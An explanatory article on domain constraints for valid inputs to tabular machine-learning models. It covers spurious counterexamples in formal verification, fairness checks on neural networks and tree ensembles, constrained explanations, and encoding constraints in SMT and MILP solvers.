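# Domain constraints on valid inputs for models of tabular data

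## What makes a table row a valid input

Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns. Each row describes one case, such as a loan application, a hospital patient or a connection between two computers, and each column (a feature) holds one fact about it. Banks, hospitals and network operators train machine-learning models on such tables to predict whether a borrower will repay, a patient will survive or traffic is malicious. The columns mix amounts, counts and categories, and they depend on one another. For example, a borrower cannot have more open credit accounts than credit accounts in total. A domain constraint is a condition like this that every row must meet to describe something that can exist. A valid input is a row that meets all the true domain constraints of its application.

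In ordinary use, rows meet these conditions because they come from real cases. The conditions start to matter when a program generates rows. A verifier tries to prove that a model behaves properly on every row in some set, or to find a row where it does not. An adversarial attack alters a real row until the model gives a wrong answer. Both search an input domain, which is the set of rows the user has specified, and if that set includes rows that describe no possible case, the search may well end on one of them. Image models mostly avoid this problem. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a picture with a few slightly altered pixels generally remains a valid picture, while a similar change to a financial record can produce one that is infeasible in the real world.

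### From a loan file to a row of numbers

A credit model takes as input numbers that other software has computed from a loan file. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) write this step as a function φ that maps an object z in the problem space (loan files, web addresses, network traffic) to a list of d numbers, φ(z), which is a point in the feature space. Any natural, legal or arithmetic constraint on z then becomes a constraint on φ(z).

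Those conditions depend on the details of φ. For their 2021 paper, Simonetto and colleagues built a table from the public records of Lending Club, an American online lender. The raw file has 151 columns per loan. They kept only loans with a final outcome, either repaid in full or written off. They discarded columns that were empty for more than 30% of the training loans, along with any information the lender does not yet have when the applicant applies. After they simplified redundant or over-detailed columns and encoded the categories, each loan had 47 numbers. They identified 94 boundary conditions (enough for a minimum and a maximum for each number), 19 features that the applicant cannot alter, and 10 relations between features.

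Many pipelines also rescale the columns. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) standardises numeric columns, which usually means subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This doesn't harm the model, but it can break constraints that compare columns. For example, an applicant with 5 open accounts out of 6 may have more open accounts than the average applicant but fewer accounts in total. After standardisation, the first number is positive and the second is negative, so a check that open accounts do not exceed total accounts rejects a valid row. Anyone enforcing the rule has to convert it to the new scale or undo the scaling first.

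Every real object yields a row that satisfies the true constraints. But a row can satisfy every written rule and still correspond to no real object, because the list of rules is incomplete.

### The kinds of constraint

Simonetto and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds (immutability, boundaries, feature types and relationships between features) and give a small formal grammar for writing them. One-hot groups fall under feature types but deserve separate treatment because they cause so many problems.

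Range and type rules apply to one column at a time. In medicine, *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* counts a body mass index as plausible between 12 and 70, and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, as plausible between 2.5% and 25%. In network security, Simonetto and colleagues use botnet data with a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes. Type rules restrict the kind of number a column may hold. A count of accounts must be a whole number, and the coding scheme in *Healthcare data quality assessment*, a study of a Korean biobank, allows only 1 and 2 for a donor's sex. Ranges are the easiest constraints to enforce. The attack in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* clamps each feature to its range, so a credit utilisation ratio that has risen to 1.3 is reset to 1.

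Range limits are a weak filter. In the Florida hospital records behind the body mass and HbA1c limits, over 99.9% of values for both measures fell within range. Range checks miss errors where each value is within its limits but the combination is invalid.

One-hot encoding represents a category by several 0/1 columns, exactly one of which is 1. Housing status might become three columns: rents, has a mortgage, owns outright. A tenant is (1, 0, 0). The pattern (1, 1, 0) would mean that someone both rents and has a mortgage on the same home, and (0, 0, 0) that they have no housing status, so both are invalid even though each entry is a legal 0 or 1. Fractional entries such as (0.5, 0.5, 0) are also invalid, even though they sum to 1. Attacks designed for images don't account for these rules. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), one such attack, *HopSkipJumpAttack*,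 produced values as high as 247,739 in the columns encoding a category named State when run without constraints. A constrained version of the attack produced only legal categories.

Immutable features are those that the person or attacker cannot change, such as age or country of birth. In the Lending Club table, the 19 immutable features are the ones the lender controls, and in the botnet table, 324 of the 756 features are immutable. Unlike a range or a category rule, immutability restricts changes from one row to another. A row for a 60-year-old applicant and a row for a 30-year-old are both valid, but no applicant can turn one into the other. The constraint therefore needs a starting row, so it belongs in a query about what an attacker could do to a particular file, not in a query about all applicants.

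Relational constraints link two or more features. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) requires open_accounts ≤ total_accounts in its credit data. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from clinical trials, where a patient's highest recorded haemoglobin level must be at least as high as the lowest. In phishing detection, the hostname cannot be longer than the web address that contains it. Some relations are conditional. For example, the Korean biobank study requires that a donor with a history of cancer also has an entry for the type of cancer.

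Others are exact equations. In the Lending Club data, the monthly instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the interest rate per period R and the number of payments T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about $332. If an attack lowers the amount to $8,000 and leaves the other columns alone, the row describes an impossible loan, because the instalment should now be about $266. In relations like this, changing one feature forces a change in another. Researchers enforce these constraints least. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review of the field, found them in 28 studies, fewer than for immutability or for ranges and types, and attributed this to their complexity.

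### Verification queries and spurious counterexamples

A verification query is the claim that a model f's output f(x) has a property Q for every input x in a domain D. For a query about whether a small change to a row can flip the decision, D is the set of all rows within some distance of that row, and Q is "same decision as for the original row". For a query about a rule that covers the whole population, D is the set of all applicants.

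Verifiers test the claim by looking for a counterexample, an x in D whose output lacks the property. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) show how to turn this search into a minimisation in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. If the property is "output at least b", the verifier minimises f(x) − b over D. A positive minimum proves the property. A negative one refutes it, and the x that attains it is the counterexample. They stress that a proof must show that no counterexample can exist, so a search that fails to find one is not enough. The problem is NP-complete even in simple cases, so a verifier may run out of time without an answer.

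D is usually written as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. Bunel and colleagues set up their search this way. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) also assumes a box for simplicity, but notes that its method extends to other domains. For a table, a box can express only the range of each feature, so the rule about accounts and the one-hot rule require additional conditions in the solver.

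A box around the valid rows of a table therefore tends to contain a great many invalid ones, and the verifier may return one of them as a counterexample. Here a counterexample is spurious if the model does break the property on that row, but the row is not a valid input because it cannot occur.

The phrase "spurious counterexample" has an older and different use in the same literature. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) speed up verification by merging neurons to get a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network never exceeds a threshold, neither does the original. They use the phrase for a point where the smaller network exceeds the threshold but the original does not. When the search finds such a point, they split some of the merged neurons and search again.

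A bad output may come from a fault in the simplified copy of the model or from an invalid row, and running the row through the original model makes it easy to tell which. If the bad output disappears, the simplified copy was at fault. If it persists, the only remaining question is whether the row is valid, which refining the network cannot settle. Ordinary software checking has the same two problems, and the system in *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) handles them in turn. It first replaces the simplified stand-ins for other functions with the real code and reruns the failing case. It then works back through the program to see whether any caller could supply those inputs. The terminology is less settled for neural networks. *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Flood, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) uses "mistaken counterexample" for network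 traffic with impossible properties, such as impossible packet sizes.

A row can be unusual and still be a valid input. Röchner and Rothlauf (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, contrast a female patient with a prostate tumour, which they class as impossible, with a male patient with a breast tumour, which is improbable but medically plausible. A counterexample like the second is not spurious, and discarding it would mean ignoring a real patient. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) examines a model that predicts whether ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The verifier found a site to which the model gave a 54% probability of sliding, in a region of the data where training examples were sparse and no sliding had been observed. Nothing about the site was impossible, so the prediction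 counts as a defect of the model.

A row's presence in real data is decent evidence that it is valid, but not proof. Medical experts who reviewed 300 randomly chosen cancer registry records for Röchner and Rothlauf judged 8% of them implausible, even though the registry already applied automatic rules and manual checks.

### A loan score with five inputs

A toy model small enough to check by hand shows what each missing constraint does. Let t be an applicant's total number of credit accounts and a the number still open, both whole numbers from 0 to 10. Let r, m and o be the one-hot columns for renting, having a mortgage and owning outright. The model computes

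score = 1 + 0.3t − 0.3a − 0.6r − 0.5m − 0.2o

and the lender wants a guarantee that the score is always above 0, perhaps because a later step takes its logarithm.

The guarantee holds on valid rows. The two account terms sum to at least zero because a ≤ t, and housing subtracts at most 0.6 because exactly one housing column is 1. The lowest possible score is 0.4, for a tenant whose accounts are all open. The table gives the result and the number of rows for each input domain.

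| Constraints kept, besides the ranges | Rows in the domain | Lowest score | Rows with a score of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ t and one-hot | 198 | 0.4 | 0 |
| a ≤ t only | 528 | −0.3 | 32 |
| one-hot only | 363 | −2.6 | 126 |
| none | 968 | −3.3 | 406 |

Without the one-hot rule, the verifier can set all three housing columns to 1 and subtract 1.3 from the score, although a real applicant would lose at most 0.6. Without a ≤ t, it can pick an applicant with ten open accounts but a total of zero. With neither rule, it does both, and the score falls to −3.3. All 406 failing rows in the largest domain are spurious, so the model fails on no valid input, but a lender who saw only the result for that domain would conclude that it fails on 42% of possible inputs.

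About a fifth of the rows in the largest domain are valid, but constraints can leave a far smaller share. A one-hot group of k columns has 2^k patterns of zeros and ones, of which k are valid. For five columns, that is 5 out of 32. With ten such groups, the valid share is (5/32)^10, or about 9 patterns in a billion. With an exact equation such as the instalment formula, the valid share is zero if the amounts can take any value in a continuous range.

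Nobody picks patterns at random, and for a verifier this makes the problem worse, because it searches for extreme outputs and every omitted constraint gives it more room to reach them. Even generative models, which learn from real tables to produce similar artificial rows, can break constraints. Stoian and colleagues trained five kinds of generative model on tables with up to 31 known constraints each. On one dataset, more than 95% of the rows from each model broke at least one constraint. Small error rates on individual constraints can add up to a rate this high. If a model breaks each of 30 independent constraints 10% of the time, about 96% of its rows will break at least one.

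### Domains that are too loose and domains that are too strict

The usefulness of a verification result depends on how the searched domain D compares with the set of valid inputs. If D contains all the valid inputs and some invalid ones, a proof for every row in D also covers every valid input, but a counterexample may be an invalid row, as with the loan model. If D contains only valid inputs but omits some, any counterexample is a real failure, but a proof does not cover the omitted rows.

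The loan model illustrates both directions. If the lender needed only a score above −4, the loosest domain would be enough to prove it, with no rules about accounts or housing, because the minimum score there is −3.3. Suppose instead that the lender wants a score above 0.45 and searches a domain that keeps both rules but leaves out tenants, because the branch that supplied the data had none. The proof succeeds because the lowest score in that domain is 0.5, but a tenant with all accounts open scores 0.4, which is below the required score.

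In practice, a domain can exclude valid rows and include invalid ones at the same time. The boundary conditions for the Lending Club table are the smallest and largest values in the training set, so a real future applicant with a higher income than anyone in that set would lie outside the domain. The ten relations are only those the researchers happened to identify, so rows that satisfy them but break a relation the researchers missed would lie inside. Proofs and counterexamples found with such a domain therefore don't automatically apply to real applicants. A counterexample is easier to check, because it is a single row that a loan officer can look at. A proof covers only the rows in D, and inspecting D will not reveal which valid rows it excludes.

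Researchers and practitioners define which rows are valid in four main ways. The first uses feature ranges alone, because a proof over the whole box they define covers every valid row inside it and doesn't depend on anyone's list of rules. The second has experts write the rules and correct them whenever the verifier returns an impossible row, as Flood and colleagues do for network traffic. The third learns the rules from data, because relations between features are hard to specify by hand. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses an attack that mines rules from data, and *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) proposes its own learning procedure. The fourth starts from the changes a person could actually make and what they would cost. For example, *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) assigns a dollar cost to raising one's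 credit score by paying to share a stranger's credit.

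## The case for proving properties over feature ranges alone

A user who specifies only feature ranges gives the verifier a box, defined by a lowest and a highest value for each column. A proof for the box covers every valid row inside it, even if domain experts disagree about the validity rules or have forgotten some of them.

A box proof also covers invalid rows that reach the model, as long as their values are in range. In the loan example above, a later step takes the logarithm of the score, so the score has to stay above zero. If a clerk enters 7 open accounts out of 5 for a tenant, the score is −0.2 and that step fails. A proof limited to valid rows does not cover such records, which experts found when they reviewed a cancer registry for Röchner and Rothlauf. A few lines of code in front of the model can reject any row with values out of range.

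Ranges also suit existing verifiers, many of which are built for boxes and save time with methods that treat each column separately.

### Searching neural networks for unfair pairs

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, a tool for checking neural networks that make decisions about people, take this approach. They check individual fairness, which requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age, get the same decision. Because the property compares two rows, the query contains two copies of the same network, one for row x and one for row x′. The solver looks for a pair that meets four conditions:

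- every value in both rows lies between its column's lower and upper limits;
- the rows agree in every column that is not protected;
- they differ in the protected column;
- the two outputs have opposite signs.

The last condition checks whether the decisions differ by comparing signs. These networks typically end in a sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability, and the probability exceeds one half exactly when the number is positive. The solver therefore does not need to compute the sigmoid. The feature limits come from the training data. In the American census data, for instance, weekly working hours run from 1 to 100. Categories are whole-number codes (race runs from 0 to 4), so invalid one-hot patterns cannot occur.

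Most networks are too complex for a solver to handle this query directly. Each hidden neuron outputs its weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, and 40 neurons give about a trillion combinations. Biswas and Rajan tried the plain query on 25 networks with a limit of 30 hours, and the solver finished only one.

Fairify makes the problem smaller before it calls the solver. It splits each column with a wide range into intervals and treats every combination of intervals as a separate box. This gave 510 boxes for a Portuguese bank's marketing data, 201 for German credit data and 16,000 for the census data.

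Within a small box, many neurons can never switch on. Suppose a neuron computes 1 + 0.02 × hours − 0.05 × age. With ages from 20 to 90 and hours from 1 to 100, the sum can reach 2. In a box with ages from 80 to 89 and hours from 51 to 60, it can't exceed 1 + 1.2 − 4 = −1.8. The neuron always outputs zero there, so the tool deletes it without changing any decision. This arithmetic takes the worst case for each column separately, so it needs only the ranges. If it can't settle whether a neuron ever switches on, the tool runs the solver on that neuron alone, given the limits on the layer before it.

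The SMT solver, Z3, then has 100 seconds to solve the reduced query. If it runs out of time, the tool also deletes neurons that stayed off in 1,000 simulated inputs and whose values appear small compared with those of active neurons. This can change the network's decisions, so any proof from this step applies to the trimmed network, which the developer would have to deploy.

Fairify reached a verdict on 19 of the 25 networks with a limit of 30 minutes each, and on three of the other six with an hour and smaller boxes. All 22 verdicts were violations, and it proved no network fair over the whole domain. This is partly because a proof of fairness has to cover every box, while one unfair pair is enough to show a violation. For 11 of the 12 census networks, the tool got through fewer than 1% of the boxes in half an hour. Proofs for individual boxes are still useful. For one German credit network,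 the tool proved 199 of the 201 boxes fair and found unfair pairs in the other two.

The violations are harder to interpret because the query doesn't require the two people to be possible. Biswas and Rajan print one pair from the census data, which they describe as two people who differ only in race. Both are 89 years old and work 59 hours a week, which is unusual but possible. The problem is their education, which the data record twice, as a category and as a number. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) notes that the two columns match one to one. The box that contains this pair allows any combination of ten education categories and six education numbers, but at most 6 of those 60 combinations can be real. The printed pair has category 9 and number 14. If the categories are in alphabetical order, as common software arranges them, category 9 is a bachelor's degree,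 while number 14 is a master's.

Anyone who favours ranges can remove the constraint in this case by dropping one of the two duplicate columns before training, as *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* does. But most related columns are not duplicates, and the 22 verdicts don't show how many of the networks treat any two possible people unfairly.

### Why tree models suit ranges

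Many models for tabular data are tree ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is below 300, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. Every test compares one feature with one threshold, so the rows that reach a given leaf form a box. The rows that reach a given combination of leaves, one per tree, also form a box, because the overlap of boxes is a box. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) states as a lemma that these boxes cover the whole input space without overlapping and that all rows in a box get the same output.

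In one example, three small trees decide on a loan from income, race and age. For an applicant with an income of 500, race code 1 and an age of 40, the trees return 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72. These sum to 2.27, which a sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.91. Every applicant with an income from 300 up to 600, a race code below 2 and an age below 50 reaches the same three leaves, and so gets the same probability. The trees divide all possible inputs into a finite number of such boxes, each defined by ranges of feature values, and a solver can analyse the boxes without visiting individual rows.

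*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* shows that proving properties over feature ranges alone works well when the columns are physical measurements. Its model predicts sliding ground from four features: groundwater depth, distance to a free face (such as a river bank), slope and shaking strength. The ranges cover 7,289 of the 7,291 sites in the data from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The model has 100 trees and classifies 82.5% of test sites correctly.

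The solver checked the model against four engineering rules. The model should not predict sliding where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. The model should not predict sliding more than 2.5 km from a free face when shaking is below 0.35 g (g is the acceleration of gravity). The fourth rule is a weaker version of the third that applies only to nearly flat ground. The model broke all four rules, and the solver found each counterexample within a second.

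Testing on sample points would probably have missed some of these failures. The violations of the distance rule lie between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the free face, on slopes below 0.05%. A three-minute search over a grid of 1.6 billion points found none of them, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. Only four observed sites fall in the region covered by the distance rule, and one in the region covered by its flat-ground version. With so few sites, none of which slid, the model had little evidence there and extrapolated badly.

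Sites in such thinly observed regions are possible, so failures there are relevant. Some of the errors are also large. At one point with groundwater at 5.65 metres, the model gave a 91% probability of sliding. Distance, slope, groundwater and shaking don't have to add up or match as accounts and instalments do, so the box of feature ranges is close to the set of valid inputs, and its counterexamples should be taken seriously.

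The same feature ranges were also enough to prove that a second model obeyed the shaking rule for every input within them. This model was trained so that stronger shaking could never lower its output. The proof checked each tree separately, because if no tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum cannot fall either. It took 0.6 seconds in total, whereas comparing two copies of the model directly took 480 seconds. The training constraint reduced accuracy to 69.3%, and the model still broke the other three rules.

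### What a percentage of the box measures

A single counterexample doesn't show how widespread a problem is. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure the share of inputs for which no change to the protected attribute alters the decision. Their method, BoxQTE, uses a query much like Fairify's, with two copies of the tree ensemble, but also records which leaves each row reaches. Each solution therefore identifies two boxes with opposite decisions. The program works out which part of one box can reach the other through a change in the protected attribute, adds the size of that part to a running total, excludes the pair and searches again. At any point, the totals give upper and lower limits on the final share. The method can also tolerate small differences in the other columns and ignore low-confidence decisions.

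On five datasets, with ensembles of 50 trees, BoxQTE reached an exact answer in all 25 set-ups within ten minutes. The best version of the competing method did so in nine of them. With no tolerance and no confidence threshold, the share that was fair ranged from 91.83% for age in the bank data to 100% for race and for gender in the census data.

The intermediate percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of the whole box, most of which may be impossible. Suppose violations fill a share u of the box and valid rows fill a share v, both small. The share of valid rows with a violation can then be anything from zero, if all violations are impossible rows, to u/v, if all are valid (or to 100%, if u is larger than v). For age in the German credit data, the fair share is 99.96%, so u is 0.04%. Up to 4% of valid rows could be affected if 1% of the box is valid, and all of them could be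 if only 0.04% of it is valid.

In the census data, the education number runs from 1 to 16, and each number matches one education level. If a table keeps both columns, that relation alone makes 15/16 of the box defined by the feature ranges impossible. The model is fair with respect to age on 99.64% of the box, and the remaining 0.36% could lie entirely inside or entirely outside the valid part. Even if no other constraint existed, the share of valid rows with a violation could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 5.8%.

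The number of violations is no better a guide to how many real borrowers a model would treat differently. For age in the German credit data, BoxQTE drew 999,987 violating inputs in 32 seconds, while the best competing test found 1,930 in an hour. BoxQTE searches very efficiently, but the dataset, as Zhao and colleagues use it, describes 600 borrowers.

In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count regions instead of measuring volume. They divide the input space at every threshold in the trees and count the cells from which a change in the protected features can shift the output by more than a chosen margin. A cell as thin as the sliver near 2.5 km counts as much as one that fills half the box. The count can help a developer compare versions of a model, and it fell when the researchers regularised their ensembles (trained them in a way that discourages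 overly complex models). Like volume, the count doesn't measure how many people a problem affects, because it includes cells full of impossible rows.

A result of exactly 100% avoids these difficulties. For race and gender in the census data, BoxQTE found no violation anywhere in the box, so there is none among valid rows, whatever the constraints are. It took less than a tenth of a second for each attribute, probably because the trees make little or no use of those columns. So this kind of fairness can be proved over feature ranges alone, even though Fairify found no such proof for a whole network.

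### The female husband

The census data have one column for sex and another for relationship, with values such as Husband, Wife and Unmarried. A fairness check that changes only sex turns a male husband into a female one. Researchers have run such checks for years. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) reports a search of a tree ensemble for pairs that differ only in sex, a definition that does not rule out a female husband. The search easily found pairs in which the model gave one person at least an 80% chance of earning under $50,000 and the other at most a 20% chance. No pair existed with more than 85% for one and less than 15% for the other.

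*FairLay-ML* (2024), a tool for finding fairness bugs, gives an example of how changing one feature alone can mislead. The model predicts that a Black male cleaner, recorded as a husband and working 80 hours a week, earns more than $50,000. If only his sex is changed to female, the prediction drops below $50,000, but if Husband is also changed to Wife, it rises above $50,000 again. The man and his realistic counterpart get the same favourable result, so *FairLay-ML* treats the original finding as a false positive.

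The data support this reading. *Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority* (2020) trained a program to turn each census row into a similar row of the opposite gender. The columns that changed most were relationship and marital status, with married husbands becoming wives or unmarried people. Occupation changed a little, and education and type of employer did not change. Changing sex alone therefore produces a row that departs from the pattern in the data on relationship and marital status, which is where *FairLay-ML* found the problem.

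Defenders of ranges can reply that the pair still tests whether the model uses sex. The two rows are identical in every other column, so the difference in sex changed the prediction. If a lender has promised that its model ignores sex, the pair proves the promise false, whether or not anyone could match the second row.

That is correct, but it doesn't show that the model treats any real person differently. Suppose one model rejects only rows that list both "female" and "husband", which harms nobody, and another ignores the sex column but rejects everyone recorded as a wife. The check that changes only sex flags the first model and passes the second. Changing sex and relationship together gives the right answer for both.

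On its own, a rule that husbands are male and wives are female would make matters worse. No husband or wife would have a valid counterpart who differs only in sex, so the fairness property would hold automatically for all of them, however badly the model treated wives. The comparison also has to change. For some of its test programs, *Fairness Invariants* (2026) flips the protected attribute and also updates the attributes that depend on it.

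Someone then has to decide which attributes those are. For example, they must decide whether a husband should become a wife or an unmarried woman. The program in *Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority* produced both. Even the basic rules are open to dispute. When students used *FairLay-ML* to look for realistic unfair cases, some argued that a separated person may still count as a husband or wife.

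The check on sex alone therefore has a narrow use. If it finds no counterexample anywhere in the feature ranges, changing the sex column never changes a decision, and this guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption about which combinations of sex and marital role are valid. If it finds a counterexample that includes a female husband, the developer learns that the model uses the column, but still needs a pair of inputs that could both describe real people before concluding that the model treats anyone unfairly.

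### Explanations that are longer than necessary

Loose domains also affect explanations of individual decisions. A formal explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Let v be the applicant's row, c the decision and f the model. A set of features X is sufficient if

for every row x in the input domain: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = c.

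A set of features X explains a decision if fixing their values guarantees that decision and no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. To test X, a solver fixes its features, lets the others range freely and looks for a row with a different decision. This is an ordinary verification query, and X can fail it because of an impossible row.

With background knowledge φ, which is a list of constraints, the condition applies to fewer rows:

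for every row x in the input domain that satisfies φ: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = c.

If a set of features is sufficient across the full feature ranges, it is also sufficient across the valid inputs, which are a subset of those ranges. An explanation found without constraints therefore remains sufficient when they are added, but it may contain features that the constraints make unnecessary. A solver can remove these one by one until every remaining feature is needed. Every explanation found without constraints therefore contains one that holds under them. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) and *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) both show this.

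Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of income. It predicts a high income for anyone married. Among the rest, it predicts a low income for men who are not husbands and a high income for everyone else. Take a separated man whose relationship is recorded as "not in family". Without constraints, the explanation for his low prediction must include that he is separated, male and not in a family. Now suppose a constraint requires every man not in a family to be separated. His marital status then follows from the other two facts, so the explanation needs only those two.

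The effect was large for the census data. Yu and colleagues extracted rules from that data and compared the average size of the smallest explanations with and without the rules, for three types of model.

| Model of the census data | Features needed without rules | Features needed with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 |
| Boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 |
| Binarised neural network | 7.51 | 3.00 |

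The gain depends on the data and the model. For boosted trees on a lending dataset, the average fell only from 1.99 to 1.80.

Constraints have the opposite effect on "why not" explanations, which name a smallest set of features whose values would have to change for the decision to change. Without constraints, the explanation for the separated man is marital status alone, because changing it to married makes the prediction high. But a married man who is not in a family breaks the rule, so under the constraint both marital status and relationship have to change. On the census data, constraints raised the average length of these explanations for boosted trees from 1.10 features to 2.13. The unconstrained explanations were shorter because they relied on impossible rows, which is a worse fault than extra length for someone who wants to know what to change.

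Impossible rows can also make other explanation tools look less reliable than they are. SHAP, a popular method, scores each feature's contribution to a prediction. Yu and colleagues treated the features that favoured the decision as its explanation. Without constraints, only 73% of SHAP's explanations for boosted trees guaranteed the prediction. When they excluded rows that broke the extracted rules, the figure rose to 94%.

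Constraints can also cause problems, including redundant explanations, as Cooper and Amgoud show. For example, a model might output "yes" for anyone who is a woman or pregnant, under the constraint that only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "she is a woman" and "she is pregnant" are both minimal explanations, although the first already covers everyone the second does. The number of such redundant explanations can become very large. In one of their constructions, the decision depends on a single feature, and a constraint sets that feature to 1 exactly when at least half of the others are 1. With 21 features, all equal to 1, there are 184,756 explanations in addition to the obvious one, because any 10 of the other 20 features form an explanation.

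Cooper and Amgoud discard an explanation if another one covers all the same valid rows and more. That leaves "she is a woman" in the pregnancy example and the single deciding feature in the larger one. This extra test makes the computation harder. Checking that a set of values guarantees a decision is already co-NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Checking that no other explanation has wider coverage is complete for a class believed to be harder still. They also offer a fast version that uses only a sample of rows, but its explanations may fail for rows outside the sample.

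An explanation over feature ranges alone avoids the redundancy that constraints create and does not depend on a list of rules. The rules that Yu and colleagues extracted held for about 99% of unseen rows on average, so a shorter explanation that relies on a rule with exceptions can lose its guarantee. Their method therefore also lists the rules behind each explanation, so that people can check any rule they doubt.

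## Writing the constraints into a solver

A user who trusts the domain constraints can put them in the query, so that the solver never returns a row that breaks them. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses this approach to search for small changes that fool an image classifier. An altered input must lie both in the set of allowed changes and in the set of valid inputs. For tables, the experts' rules become part of the definition of valid inputs, which for images is only a range for each pixel.

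Checking the rules afterwards is a poor substitute, because discarding an impossible counterexample leaves the query undecided and the solver has to search again. In the loan example, the solver could return all 406 spurious rows one at a time before the user had a proof, and with continuous features there may be infinitely many such rows. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in the related problem of verifying whether a rejected applicant could ever get a different decision. It calls an answer that breaks the constraints a loophole, and a failure to find an existing answer a blindspot. Generating many candidate changes and filtering out the impossible ones avoids loopholes but leaves blindspots, unless the candidates include every possible change.

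Kothari and colleagues recommend starting with indisputable constraints that apply to everyone, such as physical limits and the table's encoding of categories. This is the safest start because a wrong rule can make the domain too strict. An analyst can find most of these constraints in the table's documentation.

### Encoding each kind of rule

An SMT solver accepts logical formulas, so the user can enter an expert's rule almost as written. A MILP solver accepts only linear equations and inequalities, all of which must hold, but lets the user restrict some variables to whole numbers. Ranges and linear relations such as a ≤ t (open accounts do not exceed total accounts) are written the same way in both. The table shows the other common kinds of constraint, where x₀ is the value in the original row.

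| Rule | SMT | MILP |
|---|---|---|
| t is a count from 0 to 10 | integer t, with t ≥ 0 and t ≤ 10 | whole-number t, with 0 ≤ t ≤ 10 |
| exactly one housing status | exactly one of r, m and o equals 1, and the others equal 0 | r + m + o = 1, each variable 0 or 1 |
| x is immutable | x = x₀ | x = x₀ |
| x can only rise | x ≥ x₀ | x ≥ x₀ |
| if z = 1, then x is at most u | (z = 1) ⇒ (x ≤ u) | x ≤ u + M(1 − z) |

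The one-hot rule depends on how the table stores the category. Many tables drop one column from each one-hot group because the others determine it. A person in the dropped category then has zeros in all the remaining columns, so Kothari and colleagues require those columns to sum to 0 or 1. Requiring a sum of exactly 1 would exclude everyone in the dropped category.

Ordered categories often use thermometer encoding, in which each column records whether a value has reached some level. Three columns might record whether monthly income is at least $2,000, $5,000 and $10,000. The pattern (1, 0, 1) is impossible, because an income of at least $10,000 is also at least $5,000. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) excludes such patterns by requiring each column to be at least as large as the next (f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ f₃).

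Rules about how features can change often determine the solver's result. Kothari and colleagues give an example with two yes/no features, whether the applicant has applied before and whether the applicant is at least 60. The most accurate model for their 150 applicants rejects only the 42 who have a yes for both. Both features can change only from no to yes, and a solver given this rule proves that those 42 people can do nothing to change the decision. Without the rule, the solver would return an impossible change, becoming younger than 60.

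The last row of the table uses a constant M to switch an inequality on and off. Suppose a lender caps unsecured loans at $40,000 and all loans at $500,000, and z is 1 for an unsecured loan. The rule becomes

x ≤ 40,000 + 460,000(1 − z).

A $40,000 cap on unsecured loans can be written as loan ≤ 40,000 + M(1 − z), where z is 1 for an unsecured loan and 0 for a secured one. With M = 460,000, the limit on secured loans is $500,000, which the range already imposes, so the rule affects only unsecured loans. A smaller M can exclude valid loans. With M = 100,000, the inequality would also ban secured loans above $140,000, and a proof would not cover them. A very large M can let unsecured loans exceed the cap, because solvers accept values of z that differ from 0 or 1 by a small rounding error. If z is 0.99999, an unsecured loan can exceed its cap by $4.60 when M is 460,000, but by $100,000 when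 M is 10 billion.

If the condition is a comparison, the encoding needs an extra 0/1 variable, z. To express "if there are three or more late payments, then …" for a count p of at most 10, the user adds the constraint p ≤ 2 + 8z. Three or more late payments force z to be 1, and z can be used to enforce the second half of the rule. Kothari and colleagues use the same method. For continuous features, they add a gap of 0.00001 because MILP has no strict inequalities.

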